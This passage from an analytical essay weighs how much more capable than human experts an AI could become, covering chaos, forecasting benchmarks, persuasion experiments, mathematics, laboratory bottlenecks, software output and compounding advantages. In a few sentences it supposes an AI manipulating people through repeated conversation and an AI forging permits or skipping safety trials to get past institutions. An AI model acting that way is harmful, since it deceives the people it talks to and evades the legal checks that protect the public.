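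People often manage unpredictable systems by controlling them. Nobody can predict where a broom balanced on a palm will be in a minute if left alone, but a person can keep it upright by watching it and moving their hand. If errors double every two days, they grow about a thousandfold in twenty days, but correcting them every two days keeps them from more than doubling. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, which can swing chaotically. Rapid vibration can hold it upright. The physicist Freeman Dyson attributed the general idea to John von Neumann, who reportedly said in a lecture on weather around 1950 that people would predict stable processes and control unstable ones.

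Weather control is still mostly an ambition. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) describes Project Stormfury, which tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding them with silver iodide from aircraft, and a Japanese research programme that aims to make heavy rainfall less intense by 2050. In 2022 Miyoshi and Sun proposed experiments that steer a simulated chaotic system with small, well-chosen disturbances. But *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) notes that the sensitivity that makes small interventions powerful also makes their results hard to predict. It also says that no known published study had tried Miyoshi and Sun's method in a realistic simulation of the atmosphere.

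Readers debated this trade-off under a copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on the forum LessWrong. One argued that an agent with precise enough measurements and even a tiny influence could largely control a chaotic system as far ahead as it liked. Another replied that no agent can control a system beyond its own ability to predict it. The broom example shows that a short forecast can be enough if the agent keeps making corrections, but it has to stay in contact with the system. A third reader pointed out that other agents may react faster, cancel the intervention or make themselves deliberately unpredictable. This is a serious difficulty for an AI that wants to control people, since they can resist in ways a broom can't.

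Chaos makes some stories about superintelligence less plausible. Heninger and Johnson's *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes a story in which an AI makes a remark that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice in their next conversation, setting off a chain of events that no human could follow. The AI would have to predict every event in the chain from a single conversation. Heninger and Johnson add that people may be harder to manipulate if parts of human behaviour are inherently unpredictable. However, human swindlers succeed without long forecasts, by watching how their victims react and adjusting what they say. An AI that talked to someone every day could do the same.

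An agent can also choose plans that don't need a long forecast. Good pinball players try to keep the ball where they can control it, and a reader of *You can't predict a game of pinball* observed that only a fool gets into avoidable situations that require genius. A town that builds a flood wall needs to know how high the river is likely to rise in a century, but not the date of the flood. An AI might similarly prefer plans that work under many conditions. Some goals, such as making money from next month's weather, don't allow this.

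### The distance between humans and the limits

These limits rule out an omniscient AI, but they don't show how much better than humans an AI could be. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that the same reasoning would rule out human planning, since planning requires prediction and chaotic systems are both common and unpredictable. The sceptic therefore also has to claim that humans have already found nearly all the regularities that make planning possible. According to the post, there is no good reason to believe this, and any argument for it would have to leave room for the progress people still expect to make. But the post doesn't measure how many regularities remain, so it gives no reason to expect a large number either.

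AI Impacts concedes that its argument from chaos doesn't show that humans would be nearly as skilled as a superintelligence. One LessWrong reader imagined an AI that could do the work of ten trillion unusually clever people, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a human. It wouldn't be omniscient, and it might be unable to forecast the weather two months ahead, but it would be far more capable than humanity is now.

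The gap between current and best possible performance is known for a few problems, and it varies widely. Travelling-salesman programs have found a route within 0.05% of the shortest possible on a map of nearly two million cities. Weather forecasters can predict about ten days ahead, and the limit is perhaps fifteen, if the conventional estimate is right. Nobody has calculated the best possible performance at designing a drug or winning an election, and neither complexity theory nor chaos theory provides a general way to do so.

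## In which fields has AI gone beyond human experts?

Theory rarely shows how far experts are from the best possible performance, but a machine that beats them shows that they hadn't reached it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will "blow past human performance" in relatively few real-world tasks, though it did so in chess. They think that people are already close to the limit in many other areas, and that most of the remaining error is irreducible because the events are partly random.

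In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They acknowledge that it isn't clear how much these predictions should allow for minor human failings, such as a forecaster's overconfidence or a persuader's limited patience. They also accept that people are slow, but say that speed is irrelevant in most areas.

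### Irreducible error in a forecast

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, defines it as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Suppose that, given everything anyone could find out today, an event has a chance q of happening. A forecaster who gives it a probability p can then expect a score of

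q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The irreducible error is q(1 − q), and only (p − q)² depends on the forecaster's skill. If q is 70 per cent, the best possible forecaster will average 0.21, and someone who says 60 per cent will average 0.22. Small differences in score can therefore reflect real differences in skill. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect claim that (p − q)² is already close to zero for trained people. Nobody can observe q, so we have to test the claim by looking for a forecaster who reliably does better with the same public information.

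Most people are clearly not near the limit of forecasting accuracy. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

### ForecastBench

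The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on a test called ForecastBench. According to Epoch AI, the questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from databases such as Yahoo! Finance and ACLED, which records political violence and protests. The test therefore covers geopolitics, but also share prices and sport. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complains in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench's questions are unlike the ones decision-makers bring to the company. One ForecastBench question was whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup.

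AI systems improved steadily on this test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gives a Brier score of 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, and 0.102 for a version of Grok a year later. Superforecasters still led by 0.017. If their probabilities had been exactly right, that gap would mean the AI's were typically off by about 13 percentage points. The institute extrapolated that AI would catch up in November 2026.

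In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and the best AI systems, which came from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap like the one observed about 41 per cent of the time. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, where human judgement should matter most. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters had led the best AI on those questions by about 0.039 to 0.059 in spring.

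The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to adjust for differences in question difficulty. It warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although experiments have shown that teams do better. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams, so ForecastBench doesn't test it directly.

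An AI can also score well on market questions by copying the market. According to Good Judgment, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) counted 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, of whom 442 did worse than the market price. None beat the price by more than chance could explain, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. This pattern would appear if market prices were already near the limit of what anyone can predict, but also if all the forecasters stayed close to the price.

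Elections provide a little evidence that forecasters can beat prediction markets. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 races on the day before the vote. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and the prediction market Polymarket scored 0.101, where lower is better. The superforecasters would still lead if a close race in Alaska went the other way. But about two fifths of the gap comes from Iowa, where they gave the winning Democrat a 52 per cent chance and the market gave him 43. They also gave the Democratic winners in Ohio and Michigan better chances than the market did. Races on the same night tend to swing together, so part of their lead could come from one lucky guess about the national mood. Good Judgment didn't include an AI in the comparison.

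### Live contests

The forecasting platform Metaculus gives the same new questions to a team of its best human forecasters, called Pros, and a team of the best AI bots. The questions cover geopolitics, science, technology and health (Metaculus, 2026). The score depends on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to the actual outcome. A bot score of −20 means, roughly, that the bots gave that outcome a probability 18 per cent lower than the Pros did.

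| Tournament | Bots' score against Pros | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In the latest result, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), one team led by 0.26 points. The published statistics imply a margin of error of about six points either way, so we can't tell which team was better. Metaculus would need nearly 600 times as many questions to establish that such a small lead was real. The Pros look stronger as individuals. They took the top four places in a combined ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the previous season.

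A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of the best ten, so adding more bots didn't help. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) estimates that adding a good software system for searching, checking and combining forecasts improves results about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

An AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth, Hindustan Times reports. Two weeks before the end, the leading bot had 660.6 points and the next entrant had 620.6, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). The Cup has hundreds of entrants, so winning any one season takes luck as well as skill. A high rank can also reflect answering more questions than other entrants. One of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, but only 54 entrants answered more than three quarters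 of the questions, and the bot was also 33rd among those 54.

*Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argues that the bots' main advantage is the amount of research they can do. An AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week. To answer one Cup question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the website of Ethiopia's election board. He once thought AI would lose because it has poorer judgement than people do, but now suspects that people often use judgement because a proper analysis would take too long.

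Extra research helps less when everyone already has the relevant information. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports that four leading models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament and none had a better Brier score than the betting market. The models picked the same most likely result in 92 per cent of matches, so combining their forecasts would have added little. Some AI forecasters have made money on prediction markets. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch's portfolio grew by 6 per cent in about three months, and that a developer behind Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The larger gain is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because it was the sixth-best return in the market's history and the news doesn't cover traders who lost similar stakes.

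AI may also be weaker at kinds of questions that are rare in forecasting contests. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, than on ordinary ones. Both people and AI have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, the best forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year.

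Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far. AI now forecasts about as well as trained people, but hasn't meaningfully outperformed a team of them on geopolitical questions. This is weaker support for their explanation, that both are near the limit of how accurate forecasts can be, because an AI that was about to overtake people would also match them for a time. The explanation will be much more plausible if the scores stay level for several years while AI improves at everything else.

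### Persuasion

An experiment published in 2025 found diminishing returns to model size in political persuasion. Kobi Hackenburg and others showed about 26,000 Americans political messages written by 24 language models of very different sizes. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and most of that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether a message was coherent and on topic, which the best models already managed every time. A larger study the same year tested conversations and found that ten times the training compute added about 1.6 percentage points to a model's effect on people's opinions. Special training and better instructions made more difference.

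These studies compared models with each other. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people who were very good at persuasion. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each change against a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

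| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. This raised their effect by about one point, which could easily be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. No individual human did better than the AI by more than chance would explain.

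The AI's advantage seems to come almost entirely from speed, which let it make more arguments in the same time, rather than from finding arguments that a champion debater would have missed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made it write at the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. These limits also cut the number of factual claims it made from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

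So speed matters in at least one field where Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect it to. They could fairly reply that their prediction allows people to use simple tools, which the experiment took away. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A canvasser with a file of prepared paragraphs might have closed part of the gap. The results may also not carry over to speech, or to persuaders whom people already know and trust.

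Another experiment measured people's actions. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising company that had collected for Save the Children for seven years, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

The winners of these contests did not have a lasting effect on people. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in September 2026. Of those who had discussed policy, 2,782 rated the proposals again, most about ten months after their conversations.

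| | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

The AI kept 14 per cent of its effect and a small lead over the human persuaders, whose effect the researchers could no longer detect. For donations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new £1 decision four and a half months later. This fading may not matter to someone who wants to win a vote next week, but it makes one conversation a poor way to change a person's habits. Whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate is still unknown.

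Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion is still untested, because nobody in these experiments acted seriously against their own interests. They discuss an earlier study in which people donated a £20 bonus to charity, and point out that people often make such donations voluntarily. The same objection applies to a gift of £1. But their more general claim that human persuaders are close to the limit of persuasiveness looks wrong for text conversations, where the AI's immediate effect was nearly double that of the people it competed with.

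### Mathematics

AI has improved fastest in mathematics. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, the best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026. Between those dates, Epoch AI corrected the set and cut it from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores aren't exactly comparable. But the corrections fixed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, too few to explain most of the rise.

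Results on unsolved problems are less dramatic. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions, and in an official run in September 2026 with a fixed budget, AI solved only 2 of 68. Noahpinion, by contrast, describes solving them as "almost child's play" for the best models. News of individual successes is misleading because it rarely includes the number of failures.

Solving two of the 68 problems is a decent result by human standards, since people had solved none of them before then. Some may have attracted little effort, and others may be beyond any known method. A FrontierMath problem, by contrast, already has an answer that its author worked out, so solvers know one exists. The remaining open problems also tend to be harder because people and AI have already solved the easier ones.

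In June 2026 AI models took another test, made up of ten mathematical problems they had not seen before. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reports that the best model solved six and fell short of top mathematicians. With so few problems, that score is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. The test also came before GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show whether the best mathematicians are still ahead.

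Mathematics suits AI partly because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 does. Similarly, a single counterexample is enough to disprove a conjecture, and others can usually check it quickly. Noahpinion reports that an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years.

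Because mathematical work is easy to check, an AI can learn mathematics by trial and error and discard its failed attempts. Sosin, quoted in Noahpinion, puts coding and most administrative work in the same category. Long proofs are harder to check unless someone writes them in a formal language that a computer can verify.

### Laboratory work

Knowing what to do is only part of laboratory work. In a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks, such as growing cells. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. The main outcome was completion of the core sequence of tasks, which about 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet group achieved. The difference was not significant.

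Only about nine people in the whole trial succeeded on this measure, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. For example, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, though that difference could also be due to chance. The models have improved a great deal since the trial.

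The trial also compared novices with other novices, so it can't show whether AI knows more about laboratory methods than experts do. It suggests that better advice may add little when the hard part is carrying out the procedure. A beginner can read a perfect description of how to handle a pipette and still contaminate the sample, and may not notice for days. An AI can't correct that mistake if it doesn't see it and the user doesn't mention it.

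### Checking, data and noise

The fields differ in how quickly someone can check a result, how much practice an AI can get, and how much luck affects each outcome. The entries in this table are rough judgements.

| Field | Time to check a result | Practice available | Luck in each outcome | AI compared with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Minutes | Unlimited games against itself | Little | Far ahead |
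| Mathematics with known answers | Seconds | Very large | None | Level or ahead |
| Open mathematical problems | Minutes to months | Limited | None | A few successes, most unsolved |
| Persuasion by text | Minutes for opinions, months for lasting effects | Large, but needs people | High | Ahead, mainly through speed |
| Forecasting world events | Weeks to years | Limited | High | About level |
| Laboratory work | Days to weeks | Small | Moderate | Little direct evidence |

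AI tends to have a large lead over human experts in fields where results can be checked quickly and practice is plentiful. The amount of luck in a field predicts AI's lead less well than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument suggests. Poker involves so much luck that a beginner can beat a champion on any single hand, yet in 2017 a program called Libratus clearly beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. The professionals had substantial room to improve, but each hand had so much irreducible error that it took a long contest to show this.

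Libratus could practise by playing an enormous number of hands against itself, but AI forecasters can't replay real events such as elections. Testing on past events is a partial substitute. As Hindustan Times explains, developers can give a bot only the information available before a past event, see what it predicts, then change its instructions and run it again with no memory of the first attempt. Human forecasters can't do this because they would remember the result. But it is hard to keep the answer out of the bot's training data and search results. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that models do a poor job of ignoring information they already have, and it casts doubt on several earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters because those claims relied on past events.

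Games may offer another way to practise. Astral Codex Ten describes a plan by the Forecasting Research Institute to test AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and play it forward many times to find the actual chance of each outcome. They could then calculate q and measure directly how far people and machines are from the limit, though a forecaster close to the limit in Freeciv may still be far from it in real politics.

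## How much practical power does an advantage in ability bring?

How much practical power greater ability brings depends on what else a task requires. An AI that forecasts an election better than any expert still can't decide who wins it. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei of Anthropic explains this with an example from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots hardly helps. Amodei suggests considering the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon.

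He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expects their effect to fall somewhere between transforming the world within days and adding very little, and he lists five things that would hold them back.

| Limiting factor | Example | What might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Tests on cells that replace tests on live animals |
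| Missing data | Physicists lack the collider data to choose between theories | Building a bigger collider sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict far ahead how three bodies will orbit one another | Very little |
| Human institutions | Laws, drug trials and people's habits | Better-run trials, or places with simpler rules |
| Physical law | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

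Amodei expects these factors to limit an AI heavily at first, but he expects the AI to find more and more ways round them over time. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks Amodei is still too cautious. The participant argues that the effort to get round a bottleneck would exceed everything civilisation has ever spent on a single topic, so nobody can be confident that no way round exists. This is a fair objection to the claim that a bottleneck is permanent, but it doesn't show that a way round exists.

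The row on human institutions assumes an AI that obeys the law and avoids harming people. An AI willing to forge a permit or skip a safety trial would face fewer institutional obstacles, at least until someone found out.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Amdahl's law, which limits what extra copies can add to a project, also limits what faster thinking can add. Suppose that 20 per cent of a project's time goes on waiting for experiments and the rest on thinking. If the thinking becomes k times as fast, the whole project becomes

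1/(0.2 + 0.8/k)

times as fast. Thinking ten times faster speeds it up 3.6 times, and infinitely fast thinking speeds it up only 5 times. The limit depends entirely on the share of time spent waiting.

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Infinitely fast thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
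| 5% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Amodei predicts that AI could give biology and medicine 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up. If each experiment in a chain depends on the one before, the chain can speed up that much only if unavoidable waiting takes up no more than a tenth of its current duration. He thinks many important discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel. But he is very sceptical about getting 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments would still have to follow others.

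### Fewer and better experiments

The formula holds the amount of waiting fixed, although a better reasoner might need fewer experiments. Suppose a project lasts 100 weeks, of which 80 are spent thinking and 20 waiting for ten experiments of two weeks each. Thinking ten times faster cuts the total to 28 weeks. If the researcher also plans well enough to get the answer from five experiments, the total falls to 18 weeks. That makes the project 5.6 times as fast, while infinitely fast thinking with all ten experiments would make it 5 times as fast.

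Better planning can save more experiments if people now run many unnecessary ones. In the guessing game with 1,024 cards, it could save few questions for a player who already averaged eleven. Machines can avoid some waste in small games, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3, but nobody has measured how many laboratory experiments are unnecessary.

Better ideas can also shorten experiments. Amodei argues that drug trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge trials to detect any benefit. Suppose half of all patients recover without treatment. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the benefit of a drug that raises this to 55 per cent, researchers need about 1,560 patients in each group. If the drug raises it to 70 per cent, they need about 90. The smaller trial is much quicker to fill, but a trial that measures five-year survival still has to follow patients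 for five years.

Amodei argues that a lack of ability, and not just of time and data, limits progress in biology. His evidence is that a few researchers make most of the biggest discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and that some discoveries could have come years earlier. He gives the example of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system. Scientists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

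The example is weaker than it looks. In 1987 scientists noticed an odd pattern of repeated DNA, but they confirmed that it was part of an immune system only in 2007, after other researchers had read the genomes of many bacteria and viruses. Much of the delay was therefore spent collecting facts. The idea also looks obvious now because it worked, and the oddities that led nowhere have been forgotten. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a blog post from the time of GPT-4, makes a similar argument about Charles Darwin, on the grounds that evidence of natural selection had always been everywhere. But Alfred Russel Wallace had the same idea independently in the 1850s, which suggests that earlier thinkers had lacked more than talent.

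### The weakest input

Economists have a more general version of the bottleneck argument, in which output depends mostly on whichever input is scarcest. The economist Benjamin Jones applies it to Amodei's question in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He divides research into many tasks, some done by machines and the others by people, and assumes that plenty of one can't fully make up for a lack of another. For a small improvement in the machines,

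percentage gain in the rate of progress = machines' share of research spending × percentage gain in machine productivity

Returns to machine ability diminish when improving the machines reduces their share of the budget. If machines take 30 per cent of a laboratory's budget and become 10 per cent more productive, progress speeds up by about 3 per cent. The laboratory can then get its machine work done with a smaller share of its money and spend more on people, so the next 10 per cent improvement speeds up progress by less.

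The machines' share rises, however, when they learn to do tasks that only people could do. If machines did every task, their share would be 100 per cent, and a 10 per cent improvement would speed up progress by 10 per cent no matter how good they already were. So in this model returns diminish only while some tasks still need people. A developer who wants faster research may gain more by teaching an AI its first laboratory skills than by making it even better at mathematics.

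### Writing code and finishing software

Software is the best place to test these models because GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, records each stage of production. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, when undetected AI use was less common, and compared how their output changed.

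The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code while the developer types, interactive agents edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents complete an assigned task on their own. The table shows the increase in output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved bundle of changes, and a pull request is a proposal to add changes to a shared project.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All three generations |
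|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | about 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | about 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | about 30% |

Developers wrote many times as much code but released only about 30 per cent more software. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which people have to check and combine the output of each stage before it reaches the next. They fitted the model to the autocomplete results. If the output of one stage grows by a factor A, the output of the next grows by a factor of

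(0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The power of −3 comes from their estimate that human effort and the output of the previous stage are very poor substitutes for each other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean they combine only in fixed proportions). If A is infinite, the term containing it vanishes and the next stage grows by only 59 per cent. There are five such steps between a line of code and a release. By this formula, the extra code from autocomplete should raise releases by about 9.1 per cent, and unlimited code would raise them by about 9.4 per cent.

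Interactive agents did considerably better than this formula predicts, probably because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. They increased releases by twice as much as autocomplete did. As tools take over more stages, the bottleneck shifts to a later stage of the process.

Comparing 180 with 30 per cent somewhat exaggerates the loss. Only the larger figure includes the work of autonomous agents, because those agents can't release software themselves and the researchers didn't estimate an effect for them. Without autonomous agents, commits rose by about 140 per cent. The totals also add together effects on different groups of developers, and the release estimates cover only the minority who had released something shortly before adopting the tool.

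AI adoption was also not random. Developers may try new tools when they are about to be busy, and those who adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI, also made 23 per cent more commits. Randomised trials give some support for gains from autocomplete. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three company experiments with 4,867 developers and found that autocomplete raised completed tasks by 26 per cent, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. No comparable trial supports the much larger estimates for agents.

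A release is only useful if people use it. New iPhone apps grew from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months, a rough measure of use, didn't increase. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 per cent during 2025.

Demirer and colleagues take this as evidence that the extra apps aren't better matches for people's tastes. That goes a little too far, because 14 per cent of 100,000 apps is more than 21 per cent of 50,000, so more apps than before may be finding a small audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no more time to look for apps than before. If attention is what limits app use, even excellent new apps would mostly take users from old ones.

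### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company in more detail. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each completed per month. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. It compares each developer before and after they began using AI with colleagues whose use didn't change in the same months.

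The company reached its target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain, and the added pull requests were larger than before, so developers hadn't just split the same work into smaller pieces. Output grew most in newer projects and barely changed in old ones.

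Checking the work became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, automated tools soon reviewed more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rate at which engineers undid or repaired changes stayed flat, so the lighter checking had caused no visible harm by April 2026. Some damage may take longer to appear, for example if fewer people understand how the code works.

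He and his colleagues regard the result as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on its use. When they strictly controlled for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the gain was closer to 50 per cent. Engineers also knew that managers were counting pull requests. A doubling of pull requests may mean a much smaller increase in finished products, as it did on GitHub.

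Both studies measure AI that works inside organisations built around people. He and colleagues point out that spending on computers between the 1970s and the 1990s raised productivity only where companies also reorganised work and taught new skills. A similar need may partly explain why AI seems to have changed the world so little. Noahpinion quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who blames the slow economic effect on bottlenecks such as governance, while others take it as a sign that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. A slow start fits both explanations. If companies removed the bottlenecks, for example by letting AI test and release software without human approval, and output still failed to rise, that would favour diminishing returns.

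### How small advantages grow

In the software studies, AI helped with only some stages of a long process. Someone who is better at every stage can have an overall advantage far larger than their advantage at any one stage. Second Thoughts gives the example of a weak programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as necessary and who takes twice as long over each step, so the project takes four times as long. If a team is 20 per cent better at each of five stages and the gains multiply, it is about two and a half times as good overall (1.2^5 ≈ 2.5). Advantages are most likely to multiply in complicated and unfamiliar projects, where planning matters most. They don't multiply when equipment sets the pace, as when the speed of a crane limits how fast its operator can work.

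Contests can also magnify a small advantage. Gwern's chess program, which would score 94 per cent per game against Magnus Carlsen, is an example. If there are no draws, its chance of winning a five-game match, which takes at least three wins, is

0.94^5 + 5 × 0.94^4 × 0.06 + 10 × 0.94^3 × 0.06^2 ≈ 0.998

where the terms are the chances of winning exactly five, four and three games. Draws need not help Carlsen. A program that won 88 per cent of its games and drew the other 12 per cent would also score 94 per cent, and would fail to win the match only by drawing all five. Much smaller advantages become decisive too if the contest is long enough.

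| Chance of winning each round | Best of 5 | Best of 101 | Best of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 59% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 68% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 94% | 99.8% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Business can magnify advantages in other ways. Gwern points out that a shipping company keeps only a few per cent of its revenue as profit. If it spends $97 for every $100 of revenue, a planning program that saves $2 raises its profit from $3 to $5, or by two thirds. Some markets also reward the leader disproportionately. People join the social network their friends already use, so a slightly better start can win nearly all the users.

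Advantages that compound can become enormous, but often slowly. If two investors start with the same amount and one earns 8 per cent a year while the other earns 7 per cent, the first takes about 75 years to become twice as rich as the second. If they earned those percentages every month, it would take a little over six years. A small advantage therefore becomes a large one quickly for an AI only if whatever it is building grows fast.

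Many real contests lack these features. A country fights a particular war only once, so luck can't average out over a thousand rounds. The same luck can also affect many rounds, as when one recession ruins every investment a company has made. Rivals can copy a successful product or form an alliance against whoever is ahead, and a government can break up a monopoly. In markets such as restaurants, the best competitor can't serve everyone, so the second best still makes a living. The chess calculation is a poor guide to a coup but a good guide to high-frequency trading, where a company makes thousands of similar decisions a day against rivals who must keep playing.

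### Intelligence and resources

Even in chess, a weaker player can win with a big enough head start. Second Thoughts asserts that the best computer, starting without its queen, could not beat the human champion, but cites no games. The result probably depends on how much time the human has to think. Outside chess, the sides almost never start with equal forces.

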